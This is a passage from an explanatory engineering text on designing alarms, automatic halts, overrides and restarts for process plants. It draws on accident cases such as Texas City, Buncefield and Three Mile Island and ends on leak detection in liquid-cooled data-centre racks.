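Based on EEMUA 191, the alarm guide of a British association of equipment users, HSE also lists what a safety alarm needs. The alarm should be independent of the control system, have the highest priority and stay visible while it is active. The operator should have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same.

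That last condition is hard to meet when readings conflict, because the correct response depends on what the operator finds out. A designer who wants to claim more than a tenfold reduction from one alarm has to replace the operator's judgement with a fixed instruction, such as "shut the feed and open the vent". But an operator who must do the same thing every time adds little to a relay that could do it in a second.

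How long an operator can take also depends on what other protection the plant has. With a working safety instrumented system as backup, the operator can take time to investigate. But if A and B are the safety system's own transmitters, and the designer has decided that the system should wait for the operator's answer when they disagree, the only backup is the relief valve.

### What deserves an alarm

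An operator who has 28 minutes to respond to one alarm may have to divide that time among many. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682 are meant to limit this by defining an alarm as a signal of an equipment fault or abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator. Events that need no operator action do not qualify. HSE suggests writing such events, including discrepancies, to a log instead, provided that somebody assesses the log in time for technicians to act.

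Most disagreements between transmitters can reasonably wait for a technician. If A reads 6.0 bar and B reads 6.6 bar, both are far from the limit of 12 bar, and a technician can check them tomorrow. If they read 9.8 and 12.4 bar, the operator needs to act within minutes. The first disagreement needs a log entry and the second an alarm, so the designer should base the choice on the time available as well as the size of the gap.

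An alarm's priority should depend on how bad the consequences are and how soon the operator has to act. A common target is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because the ranking isn't useful if most alarms are urgent. The guides consider about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, acceptable for one operator, and about two every ten minutes manageable. An alarm flood usually means more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and it lasts until the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

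Ten alarms in ten minutes is a reasonable threshold because, if each alarm takes a minute to read and deal with, ten occupy the operator for the full ten minutes. A conflict alarm that arrives tenth in the queue waits nine minutes, so the vessel's total rises from 10 minutes to 19. The refinery near Toledo, with more than 3,700 alarms in 12 hours, averaged about 51 every ten minutes.

Several methods reduce the number of alarms. A timer can filter out signals that last a fraction of a second, and a deadband stops an alarm from repeating when a reading hovers around its limit. Suppression hides alarms that are irrelevant in the current state of the plant, such as low flow from a pump that is switched off. HSE also mentions hiding a "high" alarm once the "high-high" one has sounded. Shelving lets the operator hide an alarm temporarily, which is useful when a faulty sensor keeps triggering it.

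Suppression and shelving can hide a real hazard, so HSE wants controls that bring alarms back when they become relevant again. A conflict alarm is an obvious candidate for shelving because it may stay on for days until someone repairs a transmitter. If the operator shelves it while the vessel is at 6 bar, the alarm should return automatically when either reading approaches 12 bar.

### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

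On 24 July 1994, lightning upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The operators spent the next five hours trying to keep the plant running while liquid hydrocarbon flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve had closed. The control system showed that valve as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Liquid eventually reached the flare system and broke the flare drum's outlet line. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, records that a heater about 110 metres away ignited the escaping cloud 30 seconds later. The explosion injured 26 people.

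The false valve position conflicted with other readings, which could have exposed it. If the valve was open, liquid should have been leaving the vessel, and the level should not have kept rising. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) cites Milford Haven as a precedent and notes that the control system there did not compare the flows in and out, and that the operators did not know how to make the comparison themselves. The screens also showed the unit in small sections, without an overview.

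The operators had about five hours, far more than the vessel's 28 minutes. But alarms took up much of their attention. In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if the alarms were split equally, each operator received them at more than 12 times the rate that counts as an alarm flood.

The plant had automatic shutdowns in three areas that the company considered critical to safety. HSE's list of failings includes the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. It's hard to blame the operators alone for this, because anyone who believes a valve is open has reason to expect the vessel to drain.

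### Texas City: ten hours with a false level

The operators at Texas City in 2005 had few alarms and much more time. They were restarting a distillation tower 170 feet tall and 12.5 feet wide. Its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, so it could not measure levels above about 9 feet. One alarm was set at 72% of that span, and a separate switch should have raised another at about 78%.

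In CSB's timeline, the first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and the second alarm never sounded. The night shift filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%, when the liquid was actually at 13 feet, and then stopped for the shift change. When the day shift resumed at 9:51, the control board operator kept the outlet valve shut because he believed he had been told not to send the heavy product to storage. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* gives the feed rate as 20,000 barrels a day.

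From the feed rate and the width of the tower, anyone could have worked out how fast the level should rise. A barrel is 42 US gallons, a cubic foot is 7.48 gallons and the tower has a cross-section of 122.7 square feet, so the rise is

20,000 × 42 ÷ 24 ÷ 7.48 ÷ 122.7 ≈ 38 feet an hour

The table compares the calculated level with the transmitter's readings and the levels CSB reconstructed after the accident. The calculation starts from 13.3 feet and assumes nothing leaves the tower before 12:59.

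| Time | Transmitter | Calculated from the feed | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 89 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 122 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 133 feet | 158 feet |

The calculation later underestimates the level because the liquid expanded as the furnace heated it, but it would have made it clear throughout that the transmitter was wrong. Once liquid completely covers such an instrument, the output depends on the liquid's density and no longer on its level. The liquid became less dense as it warmed, so the reading fell while the tower filled.

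The operator believed the falling reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower heated up. The second alarm had not sounded, which seemed to confirm the reading, but he did not know what level should trigger it, and the start-up procedure did not specify one. He couldn't ask a colleague to check the sight glass, a window on the side of the tower, because it had been too dirty to read for years. The outlet flow meter added to the confusion by showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving through a shut valve. Even if that much had been leaving, the level should have risen by 43 feet between 9:51 and 11:16.

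The control system had the numbers for this comparison but showed the flow into the unit and the flow out of it on different screens. After Milford Haven, HSE had recommended overviews and summaries of the flows in and out. The procedure at Texas City did not require operators to make the calculation or include instructions for it.

At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose to 33 psi because the liquid was compressing the nitrogen above it. The crew blamed overheating, which had happened in earlier start-ups, and vented some gas. At 1:14 liquid spilled over the top into the vapour pipe and the pressure reached 63 psi. The three relief valves opened and sent liquid into a drum with a tall stack. The board operator noticed that the drum's high-level alarm had not sounded, so kept treating the problem as trapped gas. Investigators later found a hole in the alarm's float. CSB (2025) describes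 the liquid leaving the stack as a geyser.

In the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people and injured 180, the first person to see liquid overflowing from the blowdown stack reported it by radio. About 15 seconds later, the operators began to shut off the furnace fuel. The fuel valve closed five seconds before the explosion at 1:20:04 p.m., but nobody had stopped the feed. Hundreds of alarms registered at the moment of the explosion, too late to help.

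The operators had ten hours from the failure of the second alarm and about two hours from the first row of the table, which was plenty of time for a calculation that takes a minute. From the first unmistakable sign, they had roughly 20 seconds. A designer estimating the time available should therefore count from when the operator can recognise the problem, which may be long after the first false reading.

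### Why the crew at Texas City trusted the reading

The start-up procedure called for a level of 50%, and BP was probably right when it argued after the accident that following its procedures would have prevented the explosion. But CSB examined the computer records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the fatal one, and found that the level had gone above the transmitter's range in 15 of them and stayed there for more than an hour in eight. The crews ran the level high because they did not know the danger of doing so, and they knew that if it fell too low, the furnace would lose its flow and shut down, which could damage the equipment and delay the start-up.

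This also meant that the high-level alarm could no longer alert operators to an unusual start-up, because it came on during almost every one. Over the 19 start-ups, it came on 65 times and stayed on for more than 50 hours in total. The low-level alarm came on 9 times, for about five hours. On the day of the accident, the high-level alarm was on throughout, and the board operator remembered seeing that the night shift had already acknowledged it.

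The crew also had too little capacity for a difficult diagnosis. BP itself estimated that routine work on the three units the board operator controlled took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. CSB cites a study in which upsets more than doubled the workload, which would bring the total to over 21 hours. An earlier review had called for two board operators during start-ups, but only one was on duty. He had worked 29 days in a row and usually slept five or six hours a night. His experienced supervisor left at 10:47 because of a family emergency, and nobody who knew the unit took over.

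Operators had reported that the transmitter needed repair, but supervisors postponed the work until after the start-up. The day before the accident, one supervisor stopped technicians who were checking the critical alarms because there was no time. CSB quotes the engineer Trevor Kletz, who compared blaming accidents on human failing to "saying falls are due to gravity". HSE's figure of 1 in 10 would have been far too optimistic for this control room. Before using it for a start-up, a plant should check who will be there, how rested they are and which instruments work.

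### Buncefield: a level that stopped moving

Nine months later, a similar conflict arose at a fuel depot at Buncefield, north of London, with no start-up or upset under way. A pipeline was filling a large storage tank with petrol during the night of 10 to 11 December 2005. At about 3:05 a.m. the tank's level gauge stuck. The display kept showing the tank about two thirds full, and none of the gauge's alarms sounded because they depended on the same reading.

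A separate switch should have detected a very high level and closed the inlet automatically. It did not work because its test lever lacked the padlock needed to hold it in the right position. Petrol began to overflow at about 5:37 and the vapour exploded at 6:01. The blast, on a Sunday morning, injured 43 people but killed nobody.

Between 3:05 and 5:37, the pipeline delivered roughly 1,400 cubic metres into the tank, at about 550 cubic metres an hour, while the level display showed no rise. A check for a frozen level reading during filling could have raised an alarm within minutes, leaving more than two hours to close a valve. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, so the operators had good reason to doubt it, but they had no dependable second reading to compare it with.

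The operators at Texas City had a tower to watch, but at Buncefield nothing prompted the people on shift to look, so the time budget would have failed at its first step, noticing the conflict. Training the operators to diagnose faster or better wouldn't have helped. A designer who leaves conflicts to operators has to build a detector for them and test the backup that acts if the operators miss one.

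### How people respond to imperfect warnings

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. The Texas City crew no longer complied with the high-level alarm, because it was always on, but they still relied on two broken alarms, taking their silence to mean that all was well.

Dixon and Wickens (2006) studied false alarms and missed failures in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. In two experiments, 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with an automatic aid. When an unreliable aid gave false alarms, participants handled the failures less well. When it missed failures, they did worse at their other tasks, presumably because they spent more time checking the gauges themselves.

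This suggests that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, but a later experiment found that false alarms reduced both. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target while monitoring a system. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did, and misses seemed to affect only reliance.

The opposite mistake is to trust the automation too much. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who did a simulated flying task with an automatic monitor to students who did it without one. The gauges were always right, and everyone had been told so. When the monitor failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. Some students with the monitor also followed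 a wrong recommendation that the gauges contradicted. Because of this effect, called automation bias, adding a monitor can make people worse at noticing the events it misses.

The experiments used sessions of about an hour, with failures every few minutes and mostly students at the controls. Readings on the vessel conflict about once in ten years, so an operator might see three conflicts in a career. The percentages from the experiments don't apply to such rare events, but the direction of the effects probably does, since the behavior of the crew at Texas City closely matched it.

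The wording of the alarm affects whether operators learn to ignore it, even though they have the same facts either way. In the main example, only 2% of conflicts between A and B involve a real overpressure. If the system reports each conflict as "high pressure", the alarm will be wrong 98 times in 100, and operators will learn to ignore it. If it reports that the pressure readings disagree, it will be right almost every time, because two healthy transmitters on the same vessel hardly ever differ by 2.6 bar.

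### An alarm for readings that disagree

HSE asks that each alarm identify the condition, the equipment, the action required, the priority, the time and the status. A conflict alarm, such as one raised when a vessel's transmitters disagree, needs somewhat more information because the operator has to diagnose the cause.

| Item | Example | Use to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Pressure readings disagree by 2.6 bar | Makes clear that neither reading is certain |
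| Both readings and the limit | A 9.8 bar, B 12.4 bar, limit 12 bar | Shows that the conflict affects the trip |
| Recent behaviour | A unchanged for 13 minutes, B rising 0.2 bar a minute | Suggests that A may have frozen |
| Known faults | B recalibrated this morning | Gives a reason to suspect B |
| Independent check | Feed line at 13.1 bar, feed still flowing | Can rule out a reading |
| Worst case | 18 bar at 14:28 if B is right | Sets the time available |
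| Deadline | Decide and act by 14:14 | Leaves half the time as a margin |
| First action | Cut the feed by half, then check | Gains time whichever reading is right |

The operator should be able to make the independent check from the control room. Liquid flows from higher pressure to lower, so if the feed line were at 11 bar and still delivering, the vessel could not be at 12.4 bar and B would have to be wrong. At 13.1 bar, both readings remain possible and the operator has to look further. Sending someone to the vessel is budgeted at 20 minutes and would miss the 14:14 deadline, unless cutting the feed has already slowed the rise.

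Showing operators that A has not changed for 13 minutes is better than adding a line that names the faulty transmitter. If the system can identify the transmitter reliably, there is little need to ask operators. If its identification is unreliable, the experiment with the flying task suggests that some operators will accept it even when other instruments contradict it. The unchanged reading gives them the evidence and still leaves them a reason to check.

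A large plant should also plan for many conflicts at once. With 500 pairs of transmitters, each in conflict once in ten years, operators would see about one conflict a week, which they could easily handle. But a failed power supply or data link could cause dozens in a second. The system should then show one alarm for the shared cause, linked to a list of the affected equipment, and keep separate alarms for any vessel close to its limit.

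At Texas City, an alarm of this kind could have appeared well before 11:16 a.m. By that time, it would have shown a level reading of 93% and falling, 20,000 barrels a day flowing in, a shut outlet valve, and a calculated level of 67 feet in a tower whose transmitter could measure only up to 9 feet. The crew would first have needed to stop the feed, and they would have had two hours to do it.

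## Building the halt, the override and the restart

An operator who is busy with other alarms or still looking for the cause may not answer even a well-written conflict alarm. The designer has to decide beforehand what the system does while it waits and what it does if no answer comes.

### Five designs and what silence means in each

Sheridan's scale of automation, which Inagaki reproduces, has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores people altogether. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, so it does not act if the person doesn't respond. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action and acts if they don't. At level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards.

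For conflicting readings, the main designs are these:

| Design | If nobody answers | Time before harm | Harm if the hazard is real | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once, then inform | Has already stopped | Less than an operator needs | Severe | Low or moderate |
| Stop unless the operator vetoes | Stops | Enough to object, too little to investigate | Severe | Moderate |
| Reduce output and ask | Stays reduced, then stops | Short at full output, longer at reduced output | Severe | High |
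| Ask, and stop if no answer comes | Stops at the deadline | Enough to investigate | Severe | High, but far below the harm |
| Ask and continue | Continues | Hours or days | Limited, or another layer still protects | Very high, or stopping is dangerous |

A veto suits an operator who already knows of a harmless cause, such as that morning's recalibration of transmitter B, and can object within 30 seconds. An operator who has to find the cause needs minutes, so the system should instead prompt the operator for a decision and set a later deadline. Running at reduced output also needs a deadline, or the plant may run that way for weeks while nobody resolves the conflict.

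Some combat aircraft have a level 6 system for avoiding the ground. It tells the pilot to pull up, and takes control and pulls up only if the pilot does not. Inagaki also describes a computer simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a reactor emergency, a burst tube in a steam generator. Level 6 completed the tasks fastest on average, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operators. The simulation did not include conflicting readings, but it suggests that a veto need not slow the response.

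The earlier cost comparison also gives a rule for silence. If nobody answers, the system has learned nothing new and should take the cheaper of halting and continuing. In the main example that means halting, at $200,000 instead of an average of $1 million. Suppose that half of the operator's missed overpressures are silences, so that 5% of all questions go unanswered. Changing the default from "continue" to "stop" then changes the expected cost of asking by

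0.05 × ($200,000 − $1,000,000) = −$40,000

which brings it down from $142,800 to $102,800. The saving is real only if the deadline leaves enough time for the halt to work.

### A timed halt for the vessel

The pseudocode below reduces the feed, prompts the operator, and stops if the operator doesn't answer. It treats a reading that fails its range check as 12 bar, so a broken wire also triggers the prompt.

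```
every second:
    high = higher of A and B
    low  = lower of A and B

    if low >= 12 or high >= 14:
        halt and latch
    else if high >= 12 and no question is open and no veto is in force:
        cut the feed by half
        open a question that shows the operator A and B
        deadline = now + 15 minutes

    if a question is open:
        if the answer is "halt" or now >= deadline:
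            halt and latch
        else if the answer is "continue", with a reason:
            close the question
            start a veto that lasts 1 hour
```

Suppose B's reading of 12.4 bar is correct and the pressure is rising by 0.2 bar a minute. Halving the feed slows the rise to 0.1 bar a minute, so B reads 13.9 bar when the 15 minutes run out. In the earlier time budget, operators in the control room typically need 7 minutes to reach a decision. If their times vary as much as assumed there, about 8% of answers come too late and the vessel stops automatically.

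The limit of 14 bar deals with faster rises and wrong vetoes. Even at 1 bar a minute, the pressure takes four minutes to rise from 14 to 18 bar, and the halt stops the rise in about two. The question stays open if B falls back below 12 bar, because an intermittent fault could otherwise keep resetting the timer. The veto expires after an hour so that one hurried answer can't switch off the protection for the rest of the month.

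### Making the halt dependable

The 14-bar limit relies on A and B. If A has frozen, the operator wrongly vetoes the halt, and B then sticks at 13 bar, the pseudocode won't stop the vessel for the next hour. A separate pressure switch set at 14 bar would still stop it.

Lipták proposes a similar arrangement for whole plants, with three layers. Operators can change anything in the ordinary control system. They can change the safety system only with written approval from the plant's engineers. The last layer has its own sensors and no internet connection, and nobody can block it from shutting the plant down.

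Stages also let a designer match the action to the strength of the evidence. With the figures used earlier, cutting the feed costs $10,000 and removes 90% of a $50 million risk, so it pays for itself if at least 1 in 4,500 conflicts is real. A full halt pays for itself only if at least 1 in 250 is real. It therefore makes sense to cut the feed on weak evidence and to halt only when the evidence gets stronger or time runs short.

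Loss of power should take the system to its safe state, as it does on a furnace whose fuel valve springs shut. On the vessel, springs close the feed valve and open the vent if the power fails or a cable breaks, but every power failure then causes a spurious trip. Functions that have to keep running, such as reactor cooling, need backup power instead. Lipták points out that any operating nuclear plant would melt down if all its power supplies failed, including the backups. For valves that matter to safety, he recommends two in series with different types of actuator and different power supplies.

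A halt should also latch, meaning that it stays in force after the readings return to normal. Without a latch, the vessel would vent until the pressure fell below 12 bar, reopen its feed, and vent again when the pressure rose back above 12 bar. Each cycle would stress the equipment, and a passing operator might think the pressure was under control.

The latch should hold until a person has checked that the cause is gone and released it. The reset should permit a restart but not start anything itself, because a technician may have their hands in the equipment. It should have no effect while the hazard is present, and its button should be separate from the veto button so that nobody presses the wrong one.

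### Who has the last word

Lipták wants a last layer that nobody can overrule, while aviation has traditionally given people final authority. In *Safety and Peace of Mind in Human-Machine Collaborations*, Inagaki (2010) explains the traditional reasoning that people must be in command because they bear the final responsibility for safety, but he questions whether they must be in command at all times.

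The practical reason to let people override automatic systems is that these systems can act on false data. On Lufthansa 1829, an A321, the crew regained normal control only by switching off one air data unit. If nobody could have disabled the stall protection, the captain would have had to hold the stick back until landing. Lipták's proposal concerns plants that can shut down safely, so this incident is not a direct counterexample, but it does limit how far his rule extends.

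A partial override can be worse than none. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, then decided to land anyway but did not properly cancel the mode. The autopilot countered his push on the controls as it would a gust of wind. He pushed harder, the autopilot corrected more strongly, and the aircraft crashed. An override should therefore transfer control completely and show clearly that it has done so.

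Inagaki's case for the machine rests mainly on time. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a car that warns an inattentive driver with one that brakes by itself. Both must recognise the danger and notice that the driver isn't braking. A warning must also get the driver to act, so the probabilities of preventing the accident are

warning: *P*(danger recognised) × *P*(inaction noticed) × *P*(driver responds)

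braking: *P*(danger recognised) × *P*(inaction noticed)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, the warning prevents 66% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Both are triggered equally often when there is no danger, but braking hard on a clear road may cause a collision from behind. If 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous and the computer misreads 1% of the safe ones, automatic braking is better if a false braking does less than about 1/35 as much harm as an accident. The formula supports machine authority only when false actions do little harm or are rare, which was not true of the nose-down commands on Qantas 72.

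The machine can also be designed to prevent an action, such as a lane change into the path of a faster car. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, which ignores the driver's input for a while, from soft protection, which stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver override it with enough force. Soft protection has an advantage when the computer may be wrong, because it makes an accidental override unlikely but leaves a deliberate one possible. Requiring the vessel's operator to give a reason for a veto serves the same purpose.

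In Inagaki's analysis of engine failures during take-off, the pilot should have authority at speeds well below the decision speed V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. A better display, such as one that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", may not be enough. In experiments that Inagaki cites, shifting authority made decisions more accurate than better displays alone did.

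Other laboratory results are mixed on whether people should decide when to switch on automation. In one study, people managed resources more efficiently when they made that decision. In another, tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even when they should have. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) add in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* that people will not necessarily accept a machine that takes authority when time is short. If they don't, they may find ways to disable it.

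Where stopping is safe, designers can resolve much of the dispute by treating stopping and preventing a stop as separate powers. Anyone at the vessel should be able to stop it at any time. The power to keep it running should be limited, and should end when too little time remains to correct a mistake. Cases where people reduce a protective action that has already started are harder.

### Three Mile Island: cutting back the right response

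At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor was running at 97% power. In this type of reactor, a closed loop of water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, and a pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi) keeps the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, normally about half full of water with steam above it, controls that pressure.

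The automatic systems worked correctly at first. The turbine shut down within two seconds. As the water in the loop heated and expanded, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened at 2,255 psi. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Emergency feedwater pumps also started, but closed valves blocked both lines. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights.

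The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Cooling water was escaping as steam, and the pressure kept falling.

The emergency injection pumps then came on automatically. They could add about 1,000 gallons a minute, which was the right response to a leak. But the pressurizer's level reading was high, and the operators had learned to avoid filling the tank completely, because the steam at the top lets them control the pressure. So they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

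The level reading was misleading because it covered only the pressurizer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel had no level instrument because it was always full in normal operation. As the pressure fell, steam formed in the loop and pushed water up into the pressurizer, but the staff assumed that enough water there meant enough water over the core. A 1979 NRC bulletin concluded that the reading had apparently led the operators to end the injection too early.

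The operators could in principle have recognised that the readings conflicted. If the loop had been full and sealed, a rising level would have come with rising pressure. A high level with falling pressure makes sense only if water is escaping or boiling. But more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind.

The large pumps that circulated the water began to vibrate, and the operators switched them off. The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of the loop's capacity. The core was partly uncovered for long periods, the metal tubes enclosing about 90% of the fuel rods failed, and part of the core melted. Little radiation was released. The two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from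 a chest X-ray. If the operators had left the injection pumps at full flow, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

The same thing had nearly happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, where a relief valve stuck open, the level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors wrote in an internal memo that the core could well have been uncovered if the reactor had been at full power, but nobody passed a warning on to the other plants.

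A former shift supervisor at Davis-Besse argues in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the operators made errors only after events had gone beyond what anyone then understood about such reactors. This seems largely right. Their training had taught them to watch the level but had not prepared them for two independent failures at once.

Three Mile Island is strong evidence against letting operators cut back a protective action without limits. It is weaker evidence for removing people altogether, because the valve that stuck had opened automatically, and someone had to close the backup valve behind it to stop the leak. A narrower restriction would have been enough. The system could have let operators reduce the injection only while the temperature and pressure in the loop showed that the water was well below boiling. That condition doesn't depend on the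 level reading that misled them.

### Why people bypass protection, and how to control it

The closed valves on the emergency feedwater lines had the same effect as a bypass, the deliberate disabling of a sensor or protective function. Frequent spurious trips give staff a reason to bypass more of these functions. In *Functional Safety: Finding the right balance* (2017), the safety consultants Vaudrey and de Salis give the example of explosion suppressors that plants disable because they keep going off for no reason. The consultants argue that, beyond some point, adding automatic halts makes a plant more dangerous. They support this with a sketched curve rather than data, but the mechanism is plausible because even rare false halts add up across a large plant.

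Even short bypasses matter. A trip that fails 1 time in 100 gives no protection at all while it is bypassed. If staff bypass it for one week a year, the average probability of failure is

(7 ÷ 365) × 1 + (358 ÷ 365) × 0.01 ≈ 0.029

or almost three times the design figure.

Some bypasses are unavoidable. Technicians have to test transmitters, and Vaudrey and de Salis mention pumps with a low-pressure trip, which someone has to override before the pump can start and build up pressure. A timer can handle the pump, by restoring the trip after a minute or as soon as the pressure is normal, whichever comes first. For other bypasses, a plant needs a few rules:

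- **Permission.** Someone who understands the hazard and isn't responsible for this week's production approves the bypass in writing.
- **Time limit.** The bypass ends by itself, for example at the end of the shift, and an extension needs a new approval.
- **Visible status.** The main display shows every bypass for as long as it lasts, and the outgoing shift tells the incoming one about it. A tag must not cover the light it refers to.
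- **Compensating measures.** While B is out of service on the vessel, the plant might let A trip the vessel alone, lower the limit from 12 to 11 bar and post someone at the local gauge.

The system should refuse a second bypass on the same vessel, and the manual stop should work whatever is bypassed. When the voting rule changes because a sensor is missing, the display should show the new rule. These measures don't remove the reason for the bypass, so repeated requests for the same bypass should lead to a repair or a redesign.

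### Restarting after an unexplained conflict

Suppose the vessel halted with transmitter A reading 9.8 bar and transmitter B reading 12.4. The pressure is now zero, both transmitters agree, and the production manager wants to restart. Their agreement at zero is no evidence that either transmitter reads correctly at 12 bar.

Technicians will naturally test B first, because false high readings cause 98% of such conflicts. Suppose that their test finds 90% of faults, and that it finds nothing wrong with B. If the overpressure was false, B was faulty and the test missed it. If it was real, B was healthy. The odds that the overpressure was real are now

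(0.02 × 1) : (0.98 × 0.1) = 0.02 : 0.098

which is a probability of about 17%, up from 2%. "No fault found" on B is therefore a reason for concern. If the technicians test A as well and find nothing there either, the probability returns to 2%. If A turns out to be faulty, the overpressure was probably real, and the plant has to find out what caused it before restarting.

Good records make this easier. The system should save the readings, alarms, valve positions and answers from before the halt, and resetting the latch should not erase them. Investigators at Three Mile Island were lucky to have a data recorder, which the reactor's supplier had fitted temporarily for the original start-up and never removed.

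If no cause turns up and the plant has to restart anyway, it can replace both transmitters or install a recently calibrated third one of a different type. It can also raise the pressure in steps, for instance to 4, 8 and 9.8 bar, and compare all the readings at each one. For the first few days, a lower trip limit and a tighter deviation limit would catch a fault that comes back. The person who decides whether to restart should not be the one who decided to run before the halt. After a second unexplained conflict, the vessel should stay shut down until someone finds the cause.

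### Checking the design in service

A proof test checks whether the halt still works. It should cover everything from the pipe connection to the valve, because a technician who only feeds an electrical signal into the logic would miss a blocked pipe or a stuck valve. Vaudrey and de Salis warn that plants with many safety functions often test them poorly or too rarely. For a single transmitter with the failure rate used earlier, testing every three years instead of every year raises the probability of failure on demand from 0.01 to 0.03.

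Proof tests usually use steady, plausible signals, so engineers learn little from them about how the system handles a conflict. To test this, engineers can inject false readings on a simulator or while the vessel is safely out of service. They should freeze A while B rises, add a slow drift to B, disconnect a wire, and send repeated spikes like those on Qantas 72. For the pseudocode above, they should also leave the question unanswered and check that the vessel stops after 15 minutes. Unannounced drills with operators would show how many questions go unanswered on a busy night, which designers would otherwise have to guess.

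The plant should also compare its logs with the assumptions behind the design. The calculations for the vessel assumed one real overpressure every ten years. If two occur in the first two years, that assumption is probably wrong, because if it were right, the chance of two or more would be only about 1.8%. In a plant with 500 such vessels, though, about nine would have two or more by chance, so the plant should also check that the two-year total for all the vessels is close to 100.

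Demands on a trip can become more frequent because people start to rely on it. According to Vaudrey and de Salis, the operators at Buncefield got used to filling a tank knowing that the safety system would stop the flow. Suppose a designer expects an overfill trip to act once every ten years and to fail 1 time in 100, giving one overflow in 1,000 years. If operators use the trip to end every weekly filling, a dangerous failure of the trip leads to an overflow within a week. If such failures occur 0.02 times a year, the tank overflows about once in 50 years, even though the equipment and test results are the same.

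## Data centres and cloud services

Designers of data centres have to decide how much equipment an automatic halt may stop, from one tray of processors to thousands of servers. Switching off one tray is usually safe because other equipment can take over its work, but a halt that stops everything leaves customers without a service and can disturb the power grid. The number of machines that stop together therefore matters as much as whether any single halt was correct.

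### What happens when a rack leaks

Many AI processors give off too much heat for air cooling, so pumps push liquid coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. One of NVIDIA's GB200 racks has 72 processors in 18 compute trays, plus 9 switch trays that connect them. If a water-based coolant escapes, it can short-circuit the electronics. In its installation guide, NVIDIA recommends these responses:

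| Fault | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Leak in a compute tray | The tray's own controller starts a shutdown timer |
| Leak in a switch tray | The cluster software powers off the tray |
| Leak in a rack | Power to the whole rack goes off and the coolant valves close in both directions |
| Leak in a row | Power to every rack in the row goes off and the row's coolant pumps stop |
| Sensor fault, including false alarms from misreadings | None, but the software calls for an inspection on site |

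A tray leak also leads to an inspection, but only after the tray has started to shut down. With a suspected sensor fault, the equipment keeps running until somebody arrives. In the table, the software's diagnosis therefore determines whether the system halts or leaves the decision to people.

For a rack, the guide lists cutting the power before closing the valves. That order matters because the processors need coolant for as long as they have power. In one of NVIDIA's examples a rack has a power budget of 135 kilowatts. If its valves closed at that power and trapped 30 litres of water, an invented but plausible volume, the water would warm by about

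135 ÷ (30 × 4.19) ≈ 1.1°C a second

The furnace discussed earlier has the same problem, since its oil must keep flowing while the tubes are hot.

When a rack leaks, the cluster software, which manages the servers, has to work with the building management system, which controls the circuit breakers and valves. The two systems exchange a heartbeat signal, every five seconds by default, so each can detect a lost connection. NVIDIA's table has no row for a lost connection, so a designer has to add one. Without the building system, the cluster software can still switch off the internal power supplies of a rack where it detects a leak, but it cannot close the valves.

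### Telling a leak from a faulty sensor

NVIDIA's racks have leak sensors at three levels. Inside each tray, sensors monitor the cold plates and the small manifold that divides the coolant between them. At rack level, sensing ropes and spot sensors run along the pipes. The third level covers the main pipes and the coolant distribution units, which contain the pumps and heat exchangers.

*Leak Detection and Intervention*, a guide by Berktold, Gullbrand and colleagues from the Open Compute Project (an industry group that shares hardware designs), describes a leak-detection rope containing two or four wires separated by an insulator. Conductive coolant that bridges the wires changes the electrical resistance. A two-wire rope shows only that it is wet, while a four-wire rope also shows where.

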